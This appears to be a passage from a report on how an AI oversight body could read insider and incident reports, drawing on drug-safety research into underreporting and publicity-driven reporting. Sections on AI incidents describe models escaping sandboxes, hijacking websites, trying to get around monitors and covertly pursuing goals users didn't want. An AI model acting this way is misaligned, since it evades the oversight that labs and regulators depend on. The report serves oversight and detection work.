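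An oversight body could try to estimate the total number of hazards by comparing its own reports with those that reached a lab's internal channel, but it would have to recognise when two reports describe the same hazard. That is hard if both are short and anonymous. The two lists also wouldn't be independent. An insider whom the lab ignores may go to the oversight body next, which puts the same hazard on both lists and makes the estimate too low. The estimate becomes too high when insiders get a good answer from the lab and so have no reason to report to the oversight body as well. It would be hard to know which effect was larger.

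### The 94% figure and the spread behind it

*Under-reporting of adverse drug reactions* (Hazell and Shakir, 2006) reviewed 37 studies from 12 countries that compared spontaneous reports with a more intensive search. It found a median underreporting rate of 94%, the figure people usually quote. The middle half of the estimates ran from 82% to 98%.

That range matters more than the median for anyone who wants to estimate total cases from the number of reports. Ten reports could mean about 56 cases if 82% go unreported, or 500 if 98% do. Half of the estimates fell outside this range.

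The evidence is mixed on whether people report the worst cases more reliably. In five studies of general practice, the median underreporting rate was 95% for all drug reactions and 80% for the more serious ones. In five hospital studies, it was still 95% for serious reactions. In 19 studies of particular serious reactions to particular drugs, it was 85%. An oversight body shouldn't assume that someone would have told it about a very dangerous hazard.

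Newer reviews mostly repeat the old 94% figure. *Adverse drug reaction management in hospital settings* cites Hazell and Shakir for it, as does *Factors Associated with Underreporting of Adverse Drug Reactions by Health Care Professionals* (García-Abeijon, Costa and colleagues, 2023), which puts the share of reactions that are reported at 6–10%. The figure is a single median from two decades ago, so agreement among the many later papers that quote it adds little evidence.

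### Why health professionals stay silent

In 1976 William Inman, a British pioneer of drug safety, listed reasons why doctors don't report side effects. These became known as the "seven deadly sins". García-Abeijon and colleagues looked for these reasons, and some that later researchers added, in 65 studies of doctors, pharmacists and nurses. The table shows the share of studies that found each reason and, within those studies, the average share of respondents who gave it.

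| Reason | Studies | Respondents |
|---|---|---|
| Ignorance: not knowing what, where or how to report | 86% | 38% |
| Lethargy: no time, too much work, forgetting | 85% | 33% |
| Complacency: believing that only safe drugs reach the market | 46% | 29% |
| Diffidence: fear of looking foolish over a mere suspicion | 45% | 27% |
| Insecurity: thinking nobody can be sure the drug was to blame | 34% | 34% |
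| Fear of a lawsuit | 29% | 20% |
| Indifference: thinking that one case adds nothing | 28% | 24% |
| No feedback on earlier reports | 9% | 29% |

Where lack of feedback came up, about as many people gave it as a reason as gave complacency, even though it looks unimportant in the middle column. Very few of the surveys based their questions on Inman's reasons, so a reason may rank low only because few researchers asked about it. None of the 65 studies described the people who didn't answer, and people who ignore a survey about reporting probably don't fill in the reporting form either.

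Even so, it is fairly clear that age, sex and experience made little difference, and that most of the common reasons for not reporting are not knowing enough or not having time. García-Abeijon and colleagues saw little change since their previous review in 2009, even though these problems should be easy to fix.

### What made them report more, and for how long

Training people to report increases reporting, at least for a while. Cervantes-Arellano, Castelán-Martínez and colleagues (2024), in *Educational interventions in pharmacovigilance to improve the knowledge, attitude and the report*, pooled five randomised trials and found that the odds of a report were 4.7 times higher among trained professionals than in control groups (95% confidence interval 2.5 to 9.1). Since reports are rare, the odds ratio is close to the ratio of reporting rates. The effect varied widely between trials, so the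 average is a poor guide to what any one programme would achieve.

Cervantes-Arellano and colleagues also tracked how the odds ratios changed after the training ended.

| Months after training | Workshops | Telephone calls |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 17.0 | 4.3 |
| 8 | 4.0 | 1.7 (could be chance) |
| 12 | 3.5 | 2.5 (could be chance) |
| 16 | 3.1 | 0.7 (could be chance) |

Most of the benefit of a workshop was gone after eight months, though people who attended one still reported about three times as often after more than a year. Telephone calls had no clear effect after the fourth month. Workshops also seem to increase the usefulness of reports as well as their number. In a Portuguese trial from 2006, doctors who attended workshops sent ten times as many reports as the control group and 30 times as many reports of unexpected reactions, which are the most likely to reveal something new. The estimate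 for unexpected reactions is very uncertain, with a confidence interval from about 5 to 200.

*Increasing adverse drug reaction reporting* (Potlog Shchory, Goldstein and colleagues, 2020) describes a trial in Israel in which the effect of a reporting campaign soon wore off. One of three hospitals, chosen at random, received five months of posters, lectures, text messages and twice-weekly ward visits. Its reports rose sharply, then fell almost to their starting level. Over the whole study it produced 288 reports, against 48 from the other two hospitals combined. But staff wrote 285 of the 288 in paper binders on the wards, which the other hospitals didn't have, and sent only three through the health ministry's website. This makes it hard to separate the campaign's effect from the convenience of the binders. The binders stayed after the campaign ended and reports still fell, so convenience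 alone wasn't enough to keep reporting high.

Permanent arrangements have a better record, though the evidence is weaker because the studies were not randomised. At the end of 1984, the Royal Liverpool Hospital set up a scheme in which a pharmacist and a clinical pharmacologist reviewed new reports every week. *Adverse drug reactions* (1989), a paper on the scheme, lists 14 reports in 1984 and 76, 102 and 94 in the next three years. In Wales, general practitioners sent significantly more reports after a national reporting target was introduced. *Changes in suspected adverse drug reaction reporting* (2022) found that their reporting rate rose each year until 2018–19, with the target still in place, while other groups in the Welsh health boards showed no such change.

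Another option is to let more people report. *Adverse drug reaction reporting by nurses in Sweden* (Bäckström, Ekman and Mjorndal, 2007) studied nurses who had been given the role of reporting adverse drug reactions. Serious reactions accounted for 74% of their reports. Doctors reported about as often as they had the year before, so the nurses' reports added to the total.

### What stops an AI insider

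Fear is likely to matter much more for AI insiders than it does in the surveys of health professionals, because insiders are reporting on their own employer, while a doctor who reports a side effect is usually reporting on somebody else's product.

The closest thing to a measurement comes from other industries. *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies* (Beri and Baker, 2026) covers 30 cases from 15 industries between 1978 and 2020, drawn at random from public lists of notable whistleblowers. Employers or others clearly retaliated in 57% of the cases, and including those that Beri and Baker couldn't determine raises the figure to 67%. Speaking up harmed the careers of about half the whistleblowers. Between 20% and 30% unjustly lost their jobs, and at least four received death threats.

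Beri and Baker also looked for what made these people hesitate. Fear of retaliation was present in 43–83% of cases, the prospect of losing social standing in 47–77%, and doubt that anyone would act on the report in 40–83%. The ranges are wide because there was often no evidence either way.

None of this shows how likely an AI lab is to punish an employee who reports a concern. The lists contain famous people whose disclosures eventually succeeded. Someone who quietly told a regulator and kept their job would rarely become famous, so the lists could make retaliation look more common than it is. They probably understate the deterrents, because they leave out people who were too afraid to report. Beri and Baker acknowledge these problems and tried to reduce them by noting what they could about colleagues who had stayed silent.

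AI labs add some deterrents of their own. The AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), the non-profit behind the Third Opinion service, has collected 22 cases from AI and big technology companies. In one, Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI and refused to sign an agreement not to criticise it, which put at risk about $2 million in vested equity, or 85% of his family's net worth. According to an online post that AIWI cites, similar agreements had bound more than 500 former OpenAI employees. AIWI campaigns for whistleblowers, and it relied on public sources without contacting the companies, so its cases are better evidence of what can happen than of how often it happens.

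Insiders may also not know whether their worry qualifies as a reportable concern. This resembles the doctor's fear of looking foolish, but the doctor can at least see a patient's reaction. A lab employee with a troubling test result has to guess whether it is a bug, a known limitation or a danger, and a wrong guess may affect whether the law protects them.

Small teams also make anonymous reporting harder. If only four people saw a test result, a report that describes it narrows the search for the sender to those four, even if it is anonymous. AIWI includes a case from February 2026 in which OpenAI's security team built a version of ChatGPT with access to internal messages, email and documents. The tool compared these with leaked news stories to work out which employees had seen the information. An insider who knows about such a tool has good reason to leave out dates, model names and team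 names, the details an investigator needs. On a team of six, even adding "I work on the evaluation team" to the invented message about the escaping model might come close to identifying the sender. Fear therefore reduces the number of reports and makes the remaining ones vaguer.

### Where incidents drop out

Silence is only one of the ways in which a problem fails to reach a database. Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, describe six filters that an incident has to pass:

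- detection: someone could notice the harm;
- attribution: someone recognises it as an AI failure;
- recording: a record exists and survives;
- disclosure: the record reaches a person who reports it;
- capture: the database picks up the report;
- scope: the report fits the database's definition of an incident.

The losses compound from one filter to the next, so if four out of five incidents got through each filter, only 26% would get through all six. Mengesha and colleagues were describing public databases, which rely mostly on news stories, but an oversight body would lose incidents at much the same points. Three of these filters affected the Hugging Face breach: attribution was slow, some of the records were fake, and California ruled the event out of scope.

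Most remedies for underreporting only affect whether people disclose what they know. Better protection might persuade an engineer to report what the logs show, but it can't help if a model has altered the logs or nobody has read them.

Counts would have another weakness even if everyone reported everything. Mengesha and colleagues point out that a raw count depends on how readily people report harm, how widely they use a system, and how often each use causes harm. They illustrate this with chatbots that encourage, or fail to discourage, suicidal thoughts or self-harm. The AI Incident Database had two matching entries for the United States in 2024 and 12 in 2025. From OpenAI's figures and other public data, they estimate that harmful conversations rose from about 2.4 million to 4 million, while conversations in which users sought support with these issues rose from 4 million to 12 million.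 On these estimates, total harm grew, but the share of such conversations that were harmful fell by about 40%. The estimates rest on generous assumptions, such as that other companies' chatbots behave like OpenAI's, but they show how a count can rise while the risk per use falls.

### Two labs with the same hazard

Differences in willingness to report can easily reverse a comparison between labs. Suppose labs A and B have the same hazard. At lab A, 20 people know about it, and each has a 5% chance of reporting it. At lab B, only four people know, but each has a 50% chance of reporting it. On average, lab A would produce one report and lab B would produce two.

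| | Lab A | Lab B |
|---|---|---|
| People who know | 20 | 4 |
| Chance that each reports | 5% | 50% |
| Expected reports | 1 | 2 |
| Chance of no reports | 0.95^20 ≈ 36% | 0.5^4 ≈ 6% |

If everyone decides independently whether to report, lab B will produce more reports than lab A about 66% of the time and fewer only 14% of the time. An official who ranked the labs by number of reports would usually call lab B more dangerous, when the real difference is that its staff are more willing to speak. Dividing by the number of employees wouldn't solve this, because the number of reports depends on how many people know about the hazard and how likely they are to report it, and the official knows neither.

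Ranking labs this way would also reward intimidation, because a lab's record would look better if its staff were more afraid to report. If lab A fired someone for reporting, and the probability that each of the others would report fell to 2% as a result, the chance of hearing nothing would rise from 36% to 67%.

Colleagues don't really decide independently whether to report, which makes silence harder to interpret. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the mood at lab A allows people to speak, in which case each of the 20 people has a 50% chance of reporting. Otherwise, nobody reports. The expected number of reports is still one, but the chance of getting none is now about 90%.

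Silence is still some evidence that a lab doesn't have the hazard. An official who initially saw a 50% chance of the hazard at each lab, and then heard nothing, should lower that estimate to about 26% for lab A and 6% for lab B. These figures use the original assumptions and also assume that nobody sends false reports. So a lack of reports is reassuring only if the lab's staff would probably have reported the hazard.

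The same caution applies to AIWI's 16 anonymous cases, six of which involve OpenAI and five xAI. These companies may have had more problems, more staff willing to talk to journalists, or more journalists asking. Comparing a lab with its own past is somewhat safer, because the trend in reports follows the trend in problems as long as the share of problems reported stays the same. A new law, a round of dismissals or a change in who knows about a hazard could alter that share.

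### Which remedies carry over

Training also helps at AI labs if it is repeated. Beri and Baker recommend mandatory training on how to use a whistleblower office. The trials with health professionals suggest holding it at least once a year, and in workshops rather than through phone calls or a single campaign. The effect would probably be smaller than among doctors, because training can remove ignorance but not the fear of dismissal. Independent advice helps insiders who are unsure what qualifies, and Beri and Baker suggest that the office include a body that tells them whether they have reasonable cause to believe a violation has occurred.

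Giving feedback takes little effort and seems especially promising, given how many whistleblowers doubted that anyone would act. An oversight body could tell each sender that it has read the report, whether it has opened a file and what further detail would help, using an anonymous inbox if necessary. It should also accept reports from contractors and outside evaluators, much as the Swedish scheme accepted them from nurses. A reporting target like the Welsh one is a poor fit, since staff would probably meet it with trivial reports. However, the permanent part of these schemes is worth copying. Someone who regularly visits the lab and asks what has gone wrong would play the Liverpool pharmacist's role.

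Financial rewards are hard to transfer from securities enforcement to AI. Beri and Baker propose giving AI whistleblowers a share of any penalty, as the US Securities and Exchange Commission does when it pays whistleblowers 10–30%. Money was among the motives in 27% of their cases, even though few of the whistleblowers had any official route to a reward, and they cite experiments in which rewards made people more likely to report. But 30% of California's maximum penalty for one violation would be $300,000, much less than the $2 million that Kokotajlo put at risk. Beri and Baker argue for larger shares unless the penalties themselves are high enough. Even then, a concern that involves no violation would earn no reward, because there would be no penalty to share. Rewards would therefore encourage reports of broken commitments but do little for hazardous conditions and forecasts, which public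 channels already tend to miss.

Protection matters more for insiders than for doctors, and it has to cover the concerns people actually have. Anonymity helps those who don't trust the protection, and Beri and Baker want insiders to be able to report through a lawyer or an anonymous platform. Only four of the 30 whistleblowers they studied sought anonymity, but these were famous cases, which are a poor guide to how many people want it. Letting people on small teams start with a vague report would help, because they could add details after getting advice on which ones might identify them.

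An oversight body can also look for problems itself. For *Scheming in the wild*, Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs (2026) collected 183,420 transcripts that people had posted on X. They identified 698 incidents between October 2025 and March 2026 in which AI systems covertly pursued goals their users didn't want, or showed related behaviour. Monthly incidents rose 4.9-fold over the period while posts about the subject rose only 1.7-fold, which suggests that growing public interest doesn't explain the whole increase. This method works only for systems that the public can use, so someone has to ask the people who work with unreleased models about problems in them.

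AIWI has set up an anonymous survey open to employees of Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Microsoft AI, xAI, Anthropic and Meta. It asks what might stop them from speaking up, how they weigh concerns and which channels they would use. Such a survey can reach people who had a concern and told nobody, whom Beri and Baker's sample leaves out. The survey also shows how hard it is to combine anonymity with verification. AIWI promises not to collect metadata, but says on the same page that it monitors metadata on how people complete the survey, to catch impostors. Respondents choose to take part and needn't name their employer, so the answers can't yield an underreporting rate for each lab.

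A public authority could better estimate how much goes unreported by asking a random sample of each lab's technical staff every year whether they had seen something they thought unsafe and whether they had reported it to anyone. This survey would be the nearest equivalent to intensive monitoring on a hospital ward, provided that staff believed their employer would never see their answers.

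## Stimulated reporting: when publicity produces the reports

Stimulated reporting is a rise in reports that comes from publicity, warnings or lawsuits, without a rise in the problem itself. When people report only a small share of the problems they notice, a modest increase in that share can multiply the number of reports. If doctors report 6% of a drug's side effects and a television programme persuades them to report 18%, the regulator receives three times as many reports, though the drug is no more dangerous. An oversight body for AI labs would face stimulated reporting from the start, because escaped models and worried employees have often been in the news since the Hugging Face breach in July 2026.

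The additional reports can be false or true. Publicity can lead people to blame a drug for headaches they would have had anyway, but it can also prompt them to report real harms they had kept to themselves. In the earlier example, 20 people at lab A know about a hazard, and each has a 5% chance of reporting it. If a news story raises that chance to 25%, the expected number of reports rises from one to five. Suppose the story also leads one in 200 of the lab's 1,000 other employees to mistakenly report an ordinary software fault as an escape, which adds five false reports. The oversight body would then expect ten reports instead of one, half of them true, even though the hazard hasn't changed.

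### New drugs, warnings and lawsuits

Reports about a new drug can rise and fall without any publicity. In 1984 J.C.P. Weber found that reports about a group of anti-inflammatory painkillers in the United Kingdom rose for about two years after approval and then declined, a pattern now called the Weber effect. British guidelines at the time told doctors to watch new drugs especially closely for their first two years, which may partly explain the pattern. Later accounts often leave out Weber's observation that only reports of mild reactions declined. Doctors kept reporting serious ones, such as perforated ulcers, at a fairly constant rate.

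Many drugs do not show this pattern. In *The Weber Effect*, Hoffman, Dimbil and colleagues (2014) tracked reports in FAERS, the US database, for 62 drugs approved between 2006 and 2010. Reports typically rose for the first three quarters and then stayed level. Six of the 42 drugs with enough data to test for a decline after the second year showed a significant one. *Diverging Safety Signals*, a European study of three drugs for spinal muscular atrophy, found the Weber effect for one of them. A new reporting channel for AI insiders might well receive an early burst of reports too, as people send in concerns they have held for years, and a later fall would not mean that the labs had become safer.

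After a regulator or the press links a drug to a particular reaction, people report that reaction more often. This notoriety bias depends on the date of the warning rather than the age of the drug, but it can combine with the effect of a drug's newness to make a new drug look unusually dangerous. Pariente, Daveluy and colleagues examined British reports of suicide among people taking antidepressants in *Effect of Date of Drug Marketing on Disproportionality Measures in Pharmacovigilance* (2009). After warnings in 2003 and a television programme on the subject, the newest drug, escitalopram, had a much higher proportion of suicide reports than its competitors.

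A launch date alone could do this. Suppose 1% of reports about any antidepressant mention suicide before the programme and 10% do afterwards. An older drug with 900 reports from before the programme and 100 from after it has 19 suicide reports in 1,000, or about 2%. A drug launched just before the programme has only 100 reports, all from after it, and 10% of them mention suicide. An AI lab that began training frontier models in August 2026 would have the same disadvantage if an official compared its whole record with OpenAI's.

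Lawsuits also produce reports, because lawyers look for people who may have been harmed and sometimes file reports for them. The timing of these reports depends on the progress of the case and may have little to do with when anyone fell ill.

### How much a safety warning changes

Researchers in Bordeaux compared reports in the French national database before and after four safety alerts.

| Drug and reaction | Reports before the alert | Reports after |
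|---|---|---|
| Pergolide and damaged heart valves | 0 | 63 |
| Statins and muscle breakdown | 25 | 63 |
| Infliximab and tuberculosis | 2 | 7 |
| Newer antipsychotics and stroke | 1 | 16 |

The alert about muscle breakdown concerned one statin, cerivastatin, which its maker had withdrawn. The table leaves out cerivastatin, so the increase in that row is for other statins, which suggests that publicity about one product can increase reports about its competitors. Five of the 63 pergolide cases had happened before the alert, but nobody had reported them. Damaged heart valves can go unnoticed for years, so doctors may have found many of the others only because the alert prompted them to look.

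Broader US studies found much weaker effects. *Stimulated Reporting* (Hoffman, Demakas and colleagues, 2014) examined 100 drugs that had been the subject of an FDA alert. For 43 of them, it could also measure the change around a "sham alert", an arbitrary date five quarters before the real one. Reports rose by at least half after seven real alerts and seven sham ones. Across 61 pairs of a drug and the reaction named in its alert, reports rose by at least half for 10 pairs after the real alert and for 14 after the sham. *Existence of Notoriety Bias in FDA Adverse Event Reporting System (FAERS) Database* describes a smaller analysis in which reports increased for 11 of 31 drugs after an alert and fell or stayed level for the other 20.

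The two sets of results conflict less than they seem to. Hoffman and colleagues included a drug-reaction pair only if FAERS had at least five reports of it in the quarter before the alert. Pergolide, infliximab and the antipsychotics had two reports or fewer in the whole period before their alerts, so a similar rule would have excluded the most dramatic French cases. The sham dates also fall earlier in a drug's life, when its use is often still growing, which makes it harder to detect an effect of the real alerts. An alert may also lead doctors to prescribe less of a drug, and the study had no prescription data, so a fall in use could have hidden a greater willingness to report. AdverseEvents, Inc., a company that analysed FAERS data, paid for the study and employed most of its authors.

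The US results still make it unlikely that official warnings routinely flood the database with reports. Most FDA alerts probably get little attention. News coverage may matter more than the official notice, but Hoffman and colleagues had no measure of how much each alert received. They cite an Australian study in which the statistical link between a sleeping pill and amnesia grew stronger after media publicity.

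### Reports that come from lawsuits

In *Vaccine adverse event reporting system reporting source* (2006), Michael Goodman and James Nordin measured the effect of litigation on VAERS, the US database of suspected vaccine reactions. They searched the reports for words such as "lawyer" and "attorney", and excluded phrases such as "legal guardian". Orac, a surgeon, gives the main figures in a 2008 blog post, *How vaccine litigation distorts the VAERS database*. Excluding Lyme disease vaccines, reports linked to litigation rose from seven in 2000 to 213 in 2002. In 2002 they made up 35% of reports that mentioned autism and, excluding known allergic reactions, 87% of those that mentioned thimerosal, a preservative containing mercury. Both shares had been zero a few years earlier.

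Parents were then suing over a supposed link between vaccines and autism, which researchers have since discredited. Anyone who plotted autism reports by year would have seen them rise and might have thought the danger was growing. The database had no reliable mark for litigation, so Goodman and Nordin had to guess from the text of each report which ones were linked to lawsuits. They probably undercounted, because they could not identify claims filed through the federal compensation programme for vaccine injuries.

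Stimulated reporting is still a problem. *Identifying High‐Risk Medications for Drug‐Induced Dystonia*, a study of drugs that cause involuntary muscle contractions, found that lawyers had submitted a substantial share of its cases. The researchers tested how much this distorted the results but could not remove the distortion completely.

California's lawsuit against OpenAI could produce reports in a similar way, as former employees talk to investigators and hear what others remember. But a lawyer's name on a report doesn't reliably show that the insider is involved in a lawsuit, because insiders may use a lawyer just to stay anonymous. The oversight body should ask whether the sender is involved in a lawsuit or hopes for a reward, and shouldn't discount a report because a lawyer delivered it.

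### The Eltroxin scare

In 2007 the maker of Eltroxin, a thyroid hormone tablet taken by about 70,000 New Zealanders, changed the tablet's inactive ingredients but not the hormone. The national monitoring centre had received 14 reports about the hormone since 1973. It received the first report about the new tablets in October 2007, and newspapers and television began covering the story in mid-June 2008.

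| Date | Total reports about the new tablets |
|---|---|
| Just before the media coverage, mid-June 2008 | 43 |
| 8 July 2008 | 294 |
| 4 August 2008 | 462 |
| 2 September 2008 | 746 |

The July figure comes from *The Eltroxin formulation change*, an analysis by the monitoring centre published by Medsafe, New Zealand's drug regulator. The August figure comes from bpacnz, which advises the country's prescribers, and the September figure from Medsafe's *Media Conference Information*. Monthly reports peaked at 492 in September and fell to 21 in November, after the authorities announced that patients would have another brand to choose from.

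There is good evidence that the coverage produced much of this. Faasse, Gamble and colleagues, in *Impact of television coverage on the number and type of symptoms reported*, compared the month before each of three television stories with the month after. The median number of reports per day rose from zero to 13.5 after the first story and from 6 to 18.5 after the second, but barely changed after the third. Reports of symptoms named in the stories rose most. Southland, a thinly populated region whose local newspaper had pursued the story, supplied 18% of the first 294 reports, while Auckland, with nearly a third of the country's people, supplied 13%. Tests found that the new tablets delivered the hormone as well as the old ones did.

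The monitoring centre nonetheless concluded in July 2008 that "a real issue is apparent". It had expected patients to repeat phrases from the news, but they described similar symptoms in their own words. Some doctors sent blood test results showing low thyroid function after the switch. In 44 reports the patient had improved after giving up the new tablets, and in 15 the symptoms returned when the patient took them again. Such a return, which drug-safety staff call a positive rechallenge, is usually strong evidence, but it is weaker here because the patients knew which tablets they were taking, and expecting a symptom can be enough to cause it.

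Dew, Gardner and colleagues (2018) go further in *Public engagement and the role of the media in post-marketing drug safety*, arguing that drug monitoring worked better than usual during the scare. Most drug reactions go unreported, they say, and the coverage encouraged patients to report reactions that the system would normally have missed. This could explain why reports of the symptoms named on television rose most, because a patient who hears that others have the same eye pain may connect it with the tablets for the first time. It doesn't explain why the tablets would cause eye pain, and nobody has found a convincing reason.

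Both accounts are probably partly right. Tablets that are equivalent on average can still give some patients too much or too little hormone, and publicity then added many unrelated complaints. The 43 reports that came before the coverage are more informative than the hundreds that came after. They arrived in about eight months, compared with 14 reports in the previous three decades, and would have justified an investigation on their own.

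The assumption that publicity explained everything later caused harm in Israel. The manufacturer had dismissed the New Zealand episode as a media scare, and the Israeli health ministry never received a proper warning. *Pharmacovigilance in Israel* reports that when the new tablets arrived there in 2011, doctors started to see patients with thyroid problems but didn't connect them with the tablets, because they didn't know the formula had changed. News coverage of the change therefore cannot have influenced these doctors.

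Publicity about one problem can also crowd out reports of others. France switched to a new formula of a similar thyroid drug in 2017, and according to *Monitoring Adverse Drug Events in Web Forums*, patients reported about 32,000 effects of it that year, or 42% of the total for all drugs. At the regional centre in Nice, 1,372 of the 1,544 patient reports that staff reviewed were about this drug. An oversight body with a few investigators could easily spend months on one famous incident at one lab while reports of a worse problem elsewhere waited.

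### COVID-19 vaccines

The same thing happened on a much larger scale during the COVID-19 vaccination campaigns, including with a heavily publicised reaction that turned out to deserve a warning. British regulators noticed a possible signal of menstrual disorders in voluntary reports in January 2021. *COVID-19 Vaccines and Heavy Menstrual Bleeding* compares news coverage in Europe with reports to EudraVigilance, and finds that regulators' safety updates and the coverage that followed came before increases in reports. Patients sent more than 90% of the reports. Regulators couldn't tell from the numbers alone whether the vaccines were causing the bleeding. A Norwegian study that didn't rely on voluntary reports prompted a full review in February 2022, and regulators later asked for heavy menstrual bleeding to be added to the product information.

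A true warning can also set off many false alarms. News that one vaccine might cause rare blood clots in the brain broke in Germany on 11 March 2021. *Media coverage of COVID-19 vaccination-associated cerebral venous sinus thrombosis*, a study at a hospital in Essen, found that emergency visits for headache rose sharply in the five weeks after that date, compared with the five weeks before. The clots were a real danger, but headaches are so common that most of the additional patients presumably had nothing worse. Similarly, a report that an AI model escaped from one lab's sandbox could be accurate and still lead engineers elsewhere to mistake failed network requests for escapes.

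People's beliefs affect reporting even without a news story. *Reports of COVID-19 Vaccine Adverse Events in Predominantly Republican vs Democratic States* (Asch, Luo and Chen, 2024) analysed 620,456 US reports. A 10% increase in a state's Republican vote was associated with 5% higher odds of someone reporting a vaccine reaction and 25% higher odds of someone reporting a severe one. The study compares states rather than individuals, so it can't show why, but it seems unlikely that vaccines cause more harm in Republican states. Different AI labs also attract people with different views of the technology, which is one more reason not to rank labs by their number of reports.

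### What "tens of thousands of incidents" measured

After the Hugging Face breach, AI companies began to search their own records. Matias and Zhang write that developers quickly found similar incidents at other firms that nobody had previously discovered or disclosed. Citing unnamed sources, Mills (2026) reported in *Scoop*, for Axios, that OpenAI, Anthropic and outside researchers were investigating tens of thousands of incidents by late September 2026. OpenAI paused training of its most capable models over a weekend in late September, for the second time since July.

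The figure covers episodes in which models did things that outside evaluators would consider problematic, such as escaping a sandbox, hijacking a website or trying to get around a monitor. It includes failed attempts, and events in both internal tests and the real world. Some of the tests were similar to red-teaming, in which a lab deliberately tries to make a model misbehave. Most of the incidents were not known to have caused harm outside the labs.

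The number of incidents also depends on how much testing a lab does. Anthropic reported that its Opus 5.5 model tried to escape from its sandbox in 1.5% of runs in one set of tests. At that rate, the same model would make 1,500 attempts in 100,000 runs and 30,000 in two million. Anthropic designed those tests to make the task impossible without escaping, so the rate in ordinary work should be lower. Mills notes that companies conduct hundreds of thousands of runs or more, so even rare misbehaviour adds up. A lab that tested less would have fewer incidents to investigate and might be more dangerous as a result.

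It isn't clear what counts as one incident either. *AI*, a newsletter post that collects press coverage of the episodes (Parekh, 2026), cites a finding that OpenAI's agents hit a United Nations data site more than 16,000 times between April and June, which could count as one incident or as more than 16,000. Companies that use different counting rules could report very different totals for identical behaviour. Outside researchers may also be counting some of the same episodes as the labs.

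So the figure mainly measures how much testing the companies had done, how broadly they defined a problem and how hard they looked after July. It is little evidence of whether models became more dangerous over the summer. But the search did find real events. The agents visited the UN site before the breach became public, so publicity can't have caused their behaviour. Doctors likewise found damage that already existed after the pergolide alert prompted them to look.

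A more useful count would separate incidents nobody had noticed from those somebody had noticed but not reported. Many unnoticed incidents would mean the lab's monitoring was poor, while many unreported ones would mean staff were afraid to speak or had no one to tell. An oversight body could ask each lab for three dates per incident: when it happened, when a person first knew about it, and when it reached the review. It should also ask how many runs the lab searched. For the escape on 20 September that led to OpenAI's second pause, the first two dates are close together. Monitoring flagged it within 15 minutes, although staff took two and a half hours to stop the training.

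### Testing a wave of insider reports

Suppose the invented message about a model that "keeps getting out of its test environment" arrives with 11 similar ones in the week after 24 November, when Axios published its story about worried employees. Some senders may have waited months for a sign that others shared their concern. Others may have read the story and then seen a problem that wasn't there. Four tests would help the oversight body tell the two groups apart, though none is decisive.

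The first is whether the events happened before the publicity. If a sender describes an escape on a particular day in October and the lab's logs confirm it, the article didn't create the event. The article could still have changed how the sender interpreted the event, since an engineer who thought little of a strange network request in October may remember it as an escape in late November. A note or message the engineer wrote at the time would help settle this. The body therefore needs the dates of both the event and the report.

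Next, the body should look for details that were not in the press. The monitoring centre in New Zealand did something similar when it checked whether patients were repeating phrases from the news. An AI insider might name the tool a model used to get out, or describe an error message that no journalist had printed. The body should keep some details of its own investigations out of its public statements so that it can use them to check later reports. But a lack of detail is only weak evidence against a report, because senders may leave out details that could identify them. If several senders give the same details, they may also have heard the same rumour inside the lab, which would make their reports weaker evidence than the same number of independent ones.

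Reports that predate the publicity are perhaps the best evidence that later ones aren't just a response to it. If one message about the same model arrived in September, the later ones look more like confirmation than imitation, as with the 43 early reports about Eltroxin. But a lack of earlier reports doesn't show that the later ones are imitation. Nobody in France had reported heart-valve damage from pergolide before the alert, and 63 reports followed. A newly opened body has no earlier reports to check, but it could ask senders whether and when they had raised the matter inside the lab.

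The last test is whether reports also rise at labs that weren't in the news. If they rise only at the publicised labs, either those labs have a particular problem or the publicity affected only their staff. If they rise everywhere, staff across the industry may have become more willing to talk, or the labs may share a hazard, as the searches after July showed they sometimes do. The French statin reports show the risk of reading too much into either result.

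Comparing kinds of concern within one lab can make this test more informative. *Impact of media coverage on side effect reports from the COVID-19 vaccine* (2023) used 64,086 New Zealand reports to compare side effects mentioned in the media with control symptoms that weren't. An oversight body could similarly compare reports of escapes, which the Axios story mentioned, with reports of an unrelated concern, such as poor security around model weights. If both rise, people have probably become more willing to report in general. If only reports of escapes rise, they deserve more scrutiny, but they may still be true, because the story may have reached people who had seen one.

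If some of the 12 messages pass even one or two of these tests, the body should pursue those first and keep the rest on file. It shouldn't dismiss the whole group because of its timing. An insider who waits for publicity before speaking may be prudent, since it is harder for a lab to punish one person when many are talking.

### When to ask for reports, and how to mark them

An oversight body can ask people for reports instead of waiting for them to come forward. This makes sense when a few reports suggest a hazard and the body can work out who else would have seen it, for example everyone who ran containment tests on a certain model. Because the body knows whom it asked, it can also learn from those who report nothing. UK regulators took this approach with COVID-19 vaccines by enrolling people and following them up. *Implementation and Results of Active Vaccine Safety Monitoring During the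 COVID-19 Pandemic* states that 219 of 20,868 women and girls in the programme, about 1%, reported menstrual disorders. Voluntary reports could not have produced that percentage. But 1% is not the share that the vaccine harmed, since many people have such disorders without being vaccinated.

The body should also run a survey after a well-publicised incident, and put the same questions to labs that weren't in the news. "Has a model done anything in the past six months that its instructions didn't allow?" is a better question than "Have you seen a model escape?", which tells people what the body hopes to find. If the body plans both a public warning and a survey, it should do the survey first.

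A request for reports is itself a form of publicity. *Conducting and interpreting disproportionality analyses derived from spontaneous reporting systems* lists active monitoring projects among the causes of stimulated reporting, along with media attention and regulatory warnings. If the body writes to every engineer at one lab and then plots all reports by month, that lab will appear to have a sudden crisis. Drug regulators keep solicited reports apart from spontaneous ones for this reason, and an AI oversight body should record some additional facts about each report:

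- the date of the event, the date the sender first thought it was a problem, and the date the report arrived;
- whether the sender came forward unprompted or answered a request, and which request it was;
- any news story, colleague, lawyer or official warning that prompted the sender to write;
- whether the sender had raised the concern before, and with whom.

Senders should be free to skip any of these, because an exact date or a colleague's name could identify them. The body can still record whether a report came within, say, 30 days of a major news story about the same lab or the same kind of problem. Staff should use that label when interpreting trends, but not to lower the report's priority. To compare periods, they can count unprompted reports by event date as well as arrival date. A wave of reports that arrives in December but describes events spread evenly from March to November suggests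 that people became more willing to speak, and that the problem may have existed since the spring.

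## How much one thin, anonymous report can show

Many reports arrive alone, with nothing to compare them to. Drug regulators have separate tools for grading how likely a drug is to have caused a reaction and for scoring how much useful information a report contains. Experts often disagree about the likelihood grade, and most reports score poorly on information. Still, a single report can occasionally settle a question, and a weaker one can justify a request for records.

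### Grading whether the drug was to blame

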